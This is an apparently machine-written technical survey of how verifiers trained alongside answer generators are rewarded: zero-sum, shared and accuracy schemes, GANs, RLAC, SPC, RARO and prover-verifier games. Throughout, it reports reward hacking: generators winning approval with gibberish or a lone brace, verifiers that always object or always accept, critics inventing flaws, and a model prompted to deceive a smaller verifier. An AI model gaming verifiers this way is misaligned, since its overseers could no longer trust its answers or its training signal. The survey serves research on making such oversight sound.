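# Zero-sum versus shared rewards for verifiers trained alongside generators

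## Generators, verifiers and how each is paid

A generator is a model that produces answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems or pieces of code, and a verifier is a model that judges them. Developers of language models often train both by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces output, receives a numerical reward, and is updated to make high-reward output more likely. Co-training updates both models in the same run, so that each learns against the current version of the other. The developer must then choose how to reward the verifier. Under a zero-sum reward, the verifier gains what the generator loses, so it is rewarded for exposing errors. A shared reward gives both models the same number for the same result. The choice matters because the verifier can learn bad habits, such as approving every answer, and the generator then learns from those judgments.

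V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, divide verifiers into rule-based checks, discriminative verifiers, which output a score, and generative verifiers, which write a critique or a judgment in words. Some verifiers check only the final answer, and some check every step. Rule-based checks take little compute but fail easily. One that compares text, for example, may reject "120 minutes" where the answer key has "2 hours". Many tasks have no answer key. A proof has no final number to compare, and bad reasoning can produce a correct number, which is why Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to read and grade proofs.

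### One training step

Many of the systems discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes like this:

1. The current generator writes a group of answers to the same question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
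4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability. An optional penalty holds the model near an older copy of itself, though many implementations drop it, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes.

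If the scorer accepts two answers in a group of eight (reward 1) and rejects the other six (reward 0), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each rejected one about −0.58. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. Adding a constant to every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages, because they depend only on differences within the group.

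The same step can train a verifier. The group then consists of several critiques of one answer, and the reward scheme scores each critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for code. A fixed generator revised its program in response to each critique, and the critique received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed the unit tests and 0 if it failed.

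### Why train the verifier at all

The simplest plan is to keep the verifier fixed and train only the generator. The training step then compares the verifier's scores without checking whether the answers are right. Suppose a generator solves a hard problem in 5 of 100 attempts, and the verifier classifies 90 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong answers correctly. On average, the verifier accepts 4.5 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the answers that training makes more likely are wrong. These wrong answers probably tend to share whatever feature misled the verifier, and the next batch contains more of that feature.

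In the experiments of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned verifier beat the model it was fine-tuned from on a fixed test set, yet a generator training against it learned to get approval with a single brace or a long run of gibberish. Another fixed verifier, which outputs a verdict with no written reasoning, held up through the same kind of training, so a fixed verifier won't necessarily fail in a given run. The original model also held up, but it accepted the same two tricks more than a fifth of the time when the researchers fed them in directly. They guess that the generator was too weak to find them. If so, that verifier was safe only as long as the generator stayed weak. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that using a better fixed verifier reduced exploitation but didn't end it.

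A fixed verifier can also fall behind. As the generator improves, its answers stop resembling those the verifier was trained on, and the remaining errors get subtler. *DeepSeekMath* already made this point about its reward model, and tried continually retraining it on fresh output mixed with 10 percent old data. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved, and updating both gave the best results on all five benchmarks.

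Co-training is the obvious response. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training the generator and training the verifier. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train one model on both solutions and checks of those solutions in the same batch. Either way, the generator no longer trains against a fixed verifier. But the verifier now learns whatever its own reward favours, which may not be accuracy. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), who co-train a reasoning model with a step-by-step checker in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, warn that the checker may drift towards overly positive judgments while the reasoning becomes plausible but shallow.

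### Three design questions

Descriptions of these systems often use one word, "adversarial" or "collaborative", for what are really three separate choices.

Training schemes differ in whether the generator loses when the verifier objects. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky" generator plants an error in a step of a solution and a critic (a verifier whose output is an objection) tries to catch it. The generator scores +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses, and the critic has the opposite goal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses graded rewards. A judge votes eight times on whether the generator's answer is correct. The generator receives r, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give 0.75 and 0.25. The rewards sum to one rather than zero, which does not change the game's equilibria. In *ACC-Collab*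 (Estornell, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an actor answers, a critic comments and the actor revises. Training pushes both towards a correct final answer, so a good objection helps both.

The rewards in *RL Tango* fall between zero-sum and shared, which one-word labels hide. The generator loses a little reward for every reasoning step that the verifier marks as incorrect, but the verifier gains nothing from the loss. The verifier's reward depends on whether its final verdict matches the known answer, plus a term for formatting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) sorts two-party training into collaborative and adversarial kinds, which is a useful start but leaves the next two questions open.

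Whether the objection was right can be judged with an external anchor, meaning a label, test or frozen scorer that neither trained party can change. Xie and colleagues use unit tests, and *RL Tango* uses known answers. To imitate the situation in which nobody has labels, Kenton and colleagues withhold the known answers from debate training and rely on a frozen judge, a smaller model that the generator soon overtakes at the task. A frozen judge is an anchor in that training can't alter it, but it makes mistakes that both parties can learn to exploit.

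*CoVerRL* (2026) has one model alternate between the roles of generator and verifier, without any true labels. It uses the most common answer among the model's samples as a provisional label and relies on the verifier role to filter out cases where the samples agree on a wrong answer.

Knowing whether an answer is correct doesn't establish whether a verifier's objection to it is true. Shao and colleagues encountered this problem with proofs. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. A verifier could therefore give a flawed proof the right low score, invent a flaw that wasn't there, and still receive the full reward. To fix this, they added a second model, a meta-verifier, trained on expert ratings to check whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward for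 accurate scoring by the meta-verifier's score and a formatting check. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. The meta-verifier measured this rise, however, so it may partly reflect the verifier learning what that model rates highly.

Designs differ in whether the two roles share weights. Estornell and colleagues keep separate parameters for actor and critic, and *RL Tango* trains two models. Kenton and colleagues use a single model that plays generator or critic depending on its prompt, and in the basic version of the game roughly half of each batch trains each role. A single model is simpler to run, and skill at one role may carry over to the other, but an update meant for the generator also changes the verifier.

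Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, explain how this happens in image models that score their own pictures. Blocking the training signal from flowing back through the score closes only the direct path, because the generator's update still changes the parameters it shares with the scorer. The reward can therefore rise either because the generator finds blind spots in an unchanged scorer or because the update changes the scorer itself. Scoring with a frozen copy prevents the scorer from changing, but the generator can still exploit its blind spots.

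*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the same leak in text models. Its verifier shares the generator's weights and answers yes or no to each item on a checklist, and these answers determine the generator's reward. Training the verifier on labelled examples as well helps to anchor it, but updates can still improve the generator's objective by making the verifier answer yes more often to the model's own output. The method therefore adds a penalty for unearned yes answers.

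Systems can combine these choices in any way, which makes comparing them hard. Kenton and colleagues use opposed rewards, a frozen judge and shared weights, while Estornell and colleagues use a shared reward, true labels and separate weights. If the generator and verifier stayed honest in one system but not in the other, the cause could be the form of the reward, the use of a judge rather than true labels, or the sharing of weights.

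### Four payment schemes

The schemes below differ in what earns the verifier its reward. The generator's reward sometimes follows from that and sometimes doesn't.

| Scheme | The verifier earns when | The generator earns when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per objection | its objection succeeds; accepting an answer earns nothing | the objection fails | Kenton and colleagues |
| Accuracy reward | its verdict matches a known label, whichever way the verdict goes | the developer sets this separately, usually with a large part for a correct answer | *RL Tango* |
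| Shared reward tied to a true label | the final answer matches the label | the final answer matches the label | Estornell and colleagues |
| Shared reward tied to the verifier's own verdict | its own score for the answer is high | the verifier's score is high | Chen and Pan |

The two shared schemes look similar, but only one uses labels to tie reward to truth. Researchers who study teams of models call this label-based version a joint reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) formalises one set-up in which agents write in a fixed order and an evaluator scores the last agent's output for the whole team. That score doesn't show how much each agent contributed, which the paper's method tries to estimate.

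The version based on the verifier's own verdict is a self-reward, because the system's judgment of its answers serves as its reward for producing them. Self-Rewarding Language Models, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them, work this way. One model writes several responses, judges them, and trains on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The generator and verifier share weights, so the reward doesn't really go to two separate models.

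Real systems also mix schemes. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* gives the checker one reward for telling the model's reasoning apart from reference reasoning, which is an opposed game. It gives a second reward, at half the weight, for agreeing with the correctness of the final answer, which is an accuracy reward. The flow of text between the two models doesn't determine the scheme either. In *Critique-RL* (2025), an actor answers, a critic comments and the actor revises, and both answers are checked against the true label. A developer could use those two checks to reward the critic for judging the original answer correctly, for a correct revision, or for the improvement between them.

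### A running example

Suppose a generator produces 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. An honest checker classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly, so it flags 36 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 6 of the right ones. We can compare it with two checkers that don't read the answers, one that always accepts and one that always objects.

| Verifier | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
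|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest checker | 36 | 6 | 4 | 54 |
| Always accepts | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Always objects | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Both rivals have counterparts in real training. The verifier in *RL Tango* quickly began calling every answer wrong, at a stage when most answers were wrong, and continued until the researchers reweighted its reward signal. Shao and colleagues saw the opposite habit in a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in one go. It tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The 60 to 40 split can also change during training. A run may begin with mostly wrong answers and, if it goes well, end with mostly right ones, so a verifier habit that does well at one stage can do badly at another.

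## Paying the verifier to find errors

A game between two players is zero-sum if their rewards add up to zero in every outcome. If the generator receives g, the verifier receives −g. In a constant-sum game the rewards add up to some other fixed number c, so the verifier receives c − g. Either way the verifier can raise its own reward only by lowering the generator's. One objective covers both games:

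max over generators, min over verifiers, of E[g]

Here E[g] is the generator's average reward over questions and random choices. The developer wants the generator that does best against whichever verifier is worst for it. Researchers call this a minimax objective, regardless of which player they write first.

A quick way to test whether a training scheme is zero-sum is to look for a change that raises both rewards, which would show that the players have some interest in common. However, rewards that don't add up to a constant can still produce the same behaviour as a zero-sum game. If a player's reward contains a term that only the other player can influence, removing it changes the sum of the rewards but not what the player should do. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes an equivalence of this kind for a game in which each network has its own cost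 function.

### The generative adversarial network

The model for most of this work is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for producing images. A generator turns random noise z into a sample G(z), such as a picture of a handwritten digit. A discriminator, in the verifier's place, looks at a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. The two networks play for this value:

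V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real samples and the second is over generated ones. The discriminator is trained to maximize V and the generator to minimize it.

The discriminator is rewarded for giving real samples a high probability of being real and generated samples a low one. Half of its inputs are real, so it scores badly if it gives every sample a low probability. A discriminator that always outputs 0.01 scores about −0.01 on each fake but −4.6 on each real sample, an average of −2.3. One that always outputs 0.5 averages −0.69.

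For a fixed generator we can work out the best discriminator exactly. At any point x, it should choose the D(x) that maximises p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. The answer is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If a certain kind of picture is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, the best discriminator, D*, gives it 0.75. Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, and D* is then ½ everywhere.

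This result is of limited use to anyone who wants a verifier, because at the optimum the discriminator can't distinguish generated samples from real ones and so can't check the generator's output. The discriminator also learns to judge where a sample came from rather than whether it is true. A GAN trained on a textbook full of mistakes would learn to reproduce them. The convergence proof also assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that real training adjusts network parameters instead, so the guarantee doesn't apply and training may cycle.

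Even the standard GAN isn't strictly zero-sum in practice. Early in training, the discriminator rejects fakes so confidently that the generator's gradient nearly vanishes. If the discriminator gives a fake a 1 percent chance of being real, the slope of the generator's zero-sum objective with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before conversion to a probability) is only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which makes the slope 0.99. The tutorial describes this version as "no longer zero-sum". The two networks are still fully opposed on any single fake, though, because raising D(G(z)) helps the generator and hurts the discriminator.

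The tutorial says the relationship can also be seen as cooperative. The discriminator estimates the ratio between real and generated data and freely shares that information with the generator, which makes it "more like a teacher" than an opponent. A verifier can therefore give useful feedback even when its reward is opposed to the generator's, provided that its reward depends on accurate judgments.

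### What counts as a successful objection

An answer verifier has a harder task than a GAN discriminator because some of the generator's answers are right. In the running example, with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the outcome depends heavily on which objections are rewarded.

| Verifier | Every objection earns 1 | Only confirmed catches earn 1 | Confirmed catches, minus 0.1 per false alarm | Accuracy reward |
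|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest checker | 42 | 36 | 35.4 | 90 |
| Always accepts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Always objects | 100 | 40 | 34 | 40 |

If every objection earns a point, objecting to everything scores 100 and honest checking scores 42. If an objection earns a point only when a label confirms the error, objecting to everything still wins by 40 to 36, because false alarms carry no penalty and the honest checker misses four errors. Deducting k points per false alarm changes the scores to 40 − 60k for objecting to everything and 36 − 6k for honest checking, so honest checking wins when k is above about 0.074.

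An accuracy reward is the same scheme with a penalty of 1 for each false alarm. The verifier's accuracy score equals its catches minus its false alarms, plus the number of right answers, which the verifier does not control. For the honest checker, this gives 36 − 6 + 60 = 90.

The 0.074 threshold for the fine changes as the generator improves. If w of the 100 answers are wrong, honest checking beats blind objecting only when k is greater than w / (9 × (100 − w)). With 95 wrong answers, that means a fine above 2.1. Honest checking must also beat blind acceptance, which earns nothing and incurs no fine. With only 5 wrong answers, that requires a fine below about 0.47, so no single fine works throughout a run in which the number of wrong answers falls from 95 to 5. The accuracy reward has the same weakness, since with 95 wrong answers blind objecting scores 95 and honest checking 90. The verifier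 in *RL Tango* had this problem early in training. A GAN avoids it by always showing the discriminator equal numbers of real and generated samples.

The generator's side matters too. Suppose the developer makes each of these schemes zero-sum by charging the generator whatever the verifier earns.

- **Every objection earns a point.** A verifier that always objects costs the generator the same for every answer. All advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing.
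- **Only confirmed catches earn a point.** A verifier that always objects costs the generator one point for each wrong answer and nothing for each right one. That's a perfect training signal, but the labels supply all of it.
- **Accuracy earns a point.** The generator now loses whenever the verifier judges correctly, including when it correctly accepts a right answer. Against the honest checker, a right answer and a wrong answer cost the generator the same 0.9 points on average, so it has no reason to be right.

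A GAN can reward its discriminator for accuracy and still be zero-sum only because every sample from the generator has the same label, "fake". When the generator's answers can be right, a developer who rewards the verifier for accuracy has to set the generator's reward separately. To make the game zero-sum, the developer has to reward the verifier for finding errors, and those findings must provide information that the labels alone would not.

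### RLAC: name one flaw and let an outsider check it

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, found a setting where catches do add something. Their main task is writing short biographies, in which an eight-sentence text contains about 30 separate factual claims. Checking all of them against Wikipedia is possible but expensive, so the critic's job is to choose which claim to check. One round goes like this:

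1. The generator writes 10 biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and names a sentence, the false claim it thinks the sentence contains, and a reason.
3. An outside validator first checks that the sentence really makes the claim, so that the critic can't win by inventing one. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator 0. If the claim holds up, the generator gets 1 and the critic 0.

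The researchers derive the game from the definition of a fully correct text. A text is correct if it passes every possible check, which is the same as passing the check it is most likely to fail. Finding that worst check by brute force is hopeless when there are very many of them, so a trained critic does the searching:

max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)]

Here s is the instruction, a is the generator's text, c is the check that the critic proposes, and R is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. The rewards add up to 1 in every round, so the game is constant-sum. The updates use direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred output in a pair more likely than the rejected one. For the generator, texts that passed the check are preferred over texts that failed it. The critic proposes four checks per text, and those that caught a confirmed error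 are preferred over those that did not.

This scheme rewards confirmed catches and doesn't penalise false alarms. Under those rules, objecting without checking beats honest checking by 40 to 36. The missing penalty does no harm here because the critic cannot accept a text. It must object to every one, and its skill lies in choosing where. The critic learns to find the weakest claim but not to recognise a text without errors, so anyone who wants a verdict on the whole text still needs the validator.

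The results below are for eight-sentence biographies, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic. FactScore is the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Method | FactScore | Validator calls in training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM, a fixed reward model | 0.723 | none |
| FactTune-FS, which checks every claim | 0.867 | 438,949 |
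| RLAC | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The evidence is stronger for the saving in validator calls than for the lead over exhaustive checking. That lead is small, and the test covered only 50 people, although Wu and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated the comparison on a 4-billion-parameter model with three random seeds (0.831 against 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016). FactScore was also the validator during training, so any systematic errors it makes would inflate the scores of both methods that trained against it. On code, the method raised an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's average over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a full set of tests raised it to 55.9.

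Two further experiments, on the 4-billion-parameter model, test more directly what keeps the generator and critic accurate. In one, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and FactScore ended at 0.607, slightly below the starting model's 0.619. The generator and critic were still competing, but this did not improve FactScore without a reliable judge of which had won.

In the other experiment, they kept the validator but froze the critic. FactScore reached 0.825, slightly higher than the 0.817 of full co-training, but the generator achieved this by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, while co-training raised the number to 21.6. The share of attacked claims that were actually true also rose quickly with the frozen critic, to about 81 percent, and more slowly with the co-trained critic, to about 60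 percent. So co-training does seem to keep up the pressure on the generator, which FactScore alone would not have shown.

However, a co-trained critic must first learn to find errors that matter. On the larger model, FactScore dipped from 0.653 to 0.641 at the start, while the critic was still objecting to minor points or true statements. In one example, the untrained critic denied that the theologian Amina Wadud was a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the claim that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a mosque, when the prayer had taken place in a church hall.

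### Self-Play Critic: a generator that tries to be wrong

RLAC needs a validator that can look things up. For a single step of a mathematical argument, there is usually nothing to look up, and human labels for steps are expensive. *SPC* (Self-Play Critic) gets around this by creating errors deliberately. Its "sneaky" generator takes a correct step from another model's solution, picks one of five common types of error, and rewrites the step to contain it.

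The altered step might be harmless, so the researchers test it. They have the same model that wrote the solution finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as a real error only if the model succeeds in at least 75 percent of attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one. This test takes computation but needs no human work beyond the known final answers. It is strict, and must discard many real errors that a solver sometimes recovers from.

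A step that passes the filter goes to the critic, and the winner scores +1 and the loser −1, so this part of the training is exactly zero-sum. Two other parts are not. When an altered step fails the filter, the generator is penalised but the critic gains nothing, because the step never reaches it. The critic also trains on unaltered correct steps, and is rewarded for accepting them without any opponent losing. If those correct steps were left out, a critic that always objected would win every round. The generator's penalty matters too. When the researchers stopped applying it to harmless alterations, only 12.1 percent of the generator's steps derailed the solver, compared with 21.5 percent before any of this training.

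Over two rounds, the critic's average score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled reasoning steps, rose from 70.8 to 76.8 and then to 77.7 percent, against 75.2 for a reasoning model of the same size prompted to act as a critic. The critic's threshold for objecting moved between rounds but did not fall steadily. On PRM800K, another set of labelled steps, the first round raised the share of errors caught from 74.2 to 86.1 percent and lowered the share of correct steps accepted from 67.8 to 59.4 percent, as one would expect if rewards for catching planted errors had made the critic too quick to object. But the second round brought PRM800K back into balance, and on a third benchmark, DeltaBench, the first round shifted the critic the opposite way.

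The generator and critic also need to be similarly strong. After one round, the generator fooled the updated critic only 13.2 percent of the time, and when the researchers used data from that pairing, the critic's ProcessBench score fell from 76.8 to 72.0. They got the final score of 77.7 by pairing the updated generator with the old critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time. They suggest that overfitting caused the drop, and compare the critic to a chess player who needs an opponent of similar strength.

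SPC's generator does not learn to answer questions and is not used after training. The experiment is good evidence that opposed rewards can train a critic, but it does not test whether a generator trained this way stays truthful. Prover-verifier games add a helpful prover to the sneaky one, with the aim of training both a critic and a truthful generator.

### Telling the model from the expert

A third source of labels is a collection of good answers written by someone else. The discriminator then has the same job as in the original GAN, but with text instead of images. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) built such a system, RARO, in *Escaping the Verifier* for tasks that have no automatic check. One model with shared weights acts as both generator and critic. It answers a question as the generator, then as the critic it sees that answer next to an expert's and must pick out the expert's or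 declare a tie.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the generator's answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 | 1.15 |

Without the tie option this would be a constant-sum game. With it, the pair collects 0.15 more for a tie than for a decision. Let p be the critic's chance of picking correctly if it commits itself. A tie earns the critic more whenever p is below 0.55, and earns the generator more whenever p is above 0.4. Between those values both gain from a tie, so the game isn't quite zero-sum. (For poetry the critic's tie reward was 0.5, which still leaves a bonus of 0.1.)

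The bonus makes sense because two answers to a mathematics problem may be identical, and a critic that has to guess between them adds only noise. Removing the tie option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, from 41.3 to 38.6 percent. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.9 points, so the result supports the tie option but is not conclusive.

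Still, the critic eventually declared a tie about 70 percent of the time. The same small model ended up answering only 41 percent of held-out problems correctly, so many of those ties were probably between a right answer and a wrong one. In a variant where the critic had to decide without reasoning first, it called everything a tie, so every answer earned the same reward and the generator stopped learning.

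Cai and colleagues compared RARO with training on true labels wherever labels existed, which gives some idea of what an outside check is worth.

| Task and model size | Starting model | Best method without a verifier | RARO | Training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

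Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic, and the trained critic did nearly as well as the true check. On DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding one, the critic fell about nine points short at both sizes. These results suggest that a trained critic can substitute for labels to the extent that checking is easy, though two tasks are weak evidence. The method needs no checking program, but it still relies on giving the critic an expert's answer throughout, which for mathematics is close to having the label.

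The method is meant for tasks like poetry. GPT-5, as judge, chose the 7-billion-parameter model's poem over the human original 25.0 percent of the time, up from 5.9 percent with ordinary training on the same poems. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from better poetry and how much from GPT-5's bias toward a certain style.

Sharing weights between the generator and the critic did no visible harm. Accuracy on DeepMath was 39.4 percent with separate models and 41.3 percent with one, a difference within the noise. The system did need a store of all the generator's past answers, which supplied half of the critic's examples. Without it, the generator went back to old tricks that the critic could no longer detect.

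Other designs change which examples the discriminator is trained to score highly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats both the expert's reasoning and any of the model's own attempts that reach the expert's final answer as positive examples. Attempts that reach a different answer are negatives. In a GAN, the discriminator is trained to give the generator's output a low score, however good it is. Here, it is trained to give a high score when the generator gets the answer right, so in those cases their interests coincide.

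### Generative Adversarial Reasoner: a hard case

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, by Liu and colleagues, combines both ideas, which makes it difficult to classify. The system cuts a solution into slices of up to about 320 tokens (word fragments), and the discriminator marks each slice as sound or unsound. The generator, which the paper calls the reasoner, receives

R_m + R_s

where R_m is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and R_s is the fraction of slices that the discriminator marked as sound. The discriminator receives

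R_d + 0.5 × R_a

where R_d is the GAN objective, with slices of reference solutions as the real data, and R_a is the fraction of its marks that agree with the final answer. A mark of "sound" agrees with a correct answer, and "unsound" agrees with an incorrect one.

Take R_a by itself first, and suppose that the discriminator gives every slice of a solution the same mark.

| Final answer | Mark on every slice | Generator's reward | Discriminator's 0.5 × R_a |
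|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correct | Unsound | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect | Sound | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect | Unsound | 0 | 0.5 |

Changing the marks from unsound to sound raises the generator's reward whether or not the answer is correct, but it raises the discriminator's reward only when the answer is correct and lowers it otherwise. The GAN term has the opposite effect on correct solutions, because it rewards the discriminator for recognising the model's work as the model's, however sound it is. The game as a whole is therefore not zero-sum, despite the word "adversarial" in the title, because the two rewards conflict on wrong answers but partly align on correct ones.

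R_a also has a flaw. Suppose a solution has ten slices, nine of them sound and one with an error that makes the final answer wrong. A discriminator that marks all ten accurately agrees with the incorrect final answer on only one slice, so its R_a is 0.1. A discriminator that marks every slice wrong gets 1. R_a thus penalises accurate marking of steps whose correctness differs from that of the final answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this signal can be noisy and see the GAN term as a stabiliser, since it steers the discriminator towards the reference solutions.

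Separate tests of the parts used a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminator. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, averaged over 30 runs.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.0 |
| Correct answers only, no discriminator | 56.3 |
| Plus a fixed discriminator tuned for the task | 58.6 |
| Plus a co-trained discriminator, R_a only | 59.4 |
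| Plus a co-trained discriminator, R_d only | 60.2 |
| Plus a co-trained discriminator, both terms | 61.3 |

Co-training the discriminator with both terms added 2.7 points over keeping it fixed, about the same gain as adding the fixed discriminator had given. The opposed term alone scored 0.8 points higher than the accuracy term alone, but that gap is too small to rank them on 30 problems. All of these versions also reward the generator for correct final answers, so known labels constrained it whatever the discriminator did.

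One experiment removed that support. The generator stopped after three slices, before reaching any answer, and its only reward was the discriminator's score for those slices. It scored 57.7, slightly above the 56.3 from training on correct answers, and training took 6 hours instead of 16. Rewarding resemblance to good reasoning apparently worked well enough over so short a run. But resemblance is most of what the GAN term can teach. In another trial, the researchers trained the discriminator to recognise the reasoning style of Google's Gemini model. Human experts could tell the generator's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3 percent of the time before the generator trained against this discriminator, and 55.9 percent afterwards, which is close to guessing. A generator that can copy a good reasoner's style this closely might do so without learning to reason well, and a longer run without answer labels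 would test this.

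## Prover-verifier games: partly opposed, partly shared interests

In a prover-verifier game, a verifier decides whether a claim is true after a generator has argued for it. Researchers call this generator a prover. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced these games for neural networks. Their verifier earns its reward by giving the right verdict. The prover earns its reward when the verdict is "yes", whether or not "yes" is right. With 1 point for success, the rewards look like this:

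| Claim | Verdict | Prover | Verifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| True | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The prover and verifier receive the same reward on true claims, while on false claims one gains what the other loses. The game as a whole isn't zero-sum, because both gain when the verifier changes its answer on a true claim from "no" to "yes".

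The real game uses losses instead of points. If the verifier raises its probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9, the prover's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11. On a true claim the verifier's loss falls by the same amount, while on a false claim it rises from 0.69 to 2.30.

Under this scheme, a verifier that always objects gets no reward on true claims, which avoids a weakness of rewarding verifiers only for the errors they find. The scheme also rewards a prover with a true claim for making its argument easy to check. But computing the verifier's reward requires the correct verdict, so training still needs labels.

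### Completeness and soundness

The vocabulary comes from interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory where a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover that it can't trust. A good verifier has two properties:

- **Completeness:** some prover can always convince the verifier when the claim is true.
- **Soundness:** no prover can convince the verifier when the claim is false.

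A verifier can achieve completeness alone by always accepting, or soundness alone by always objecting. Completeness needs only one good prover, but soundness must hold against every possible prover, so high accuracy during training is poor evidence of soundness. The verifier may have learned to detect false claims from a habit of the prover it trained with, and a different prover may not have that habit.

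*Odds Law* (2026) quantifies the risk as the highest rate at which any generator could get wrong answers past a fixed verifier. This rate is low by design for a formal proof checker, but it often isn't low for a learned reward model.

Anil and colleagues estimate soundness by freezing the trained verifier and then training the prover further against it. Telling a prover to deceive is a much weaker test. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to convince a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, of wrong answers to hard science questions. It fooled Haiku in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 of 198 when its prompt also said that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Neither model had trained for the game, so a prover that learned from its failures might do considerably better.

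### Why the verifier should commit first

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) picks its best response. The leader chooses with that response in mind.

Anil and colleagues use a guessing game to show why the order matters. The prover sees a bit, 0 or 1, and tries to get the verifier to guess 1. The verifier must guess the bit from the prover's message alone. The prover may send the true bit or a blank, but it can't send a 1 when the bit is 0, much as a false claim has no valid proof.

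If the verifier leads, it can commit to guessing 1 only when it receives a 1. The prover's best response is to send a 1 whenever it can, so the verifier always guesses correctly.

If the prover leads, it does better by always sending blanks. If it committed to sending the true bit and the verifier responded with 99 percent confidence in the right guess, the prover's average loss would be 2.3, because it loses heavily whenever the bit is 0. With blanks, the verifier can only give each bit a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". The failure depends on the logarithm in the loss. If the prover's reward were the plain probability of a 1, it would average one half either way, and blanks would give it no advantage.

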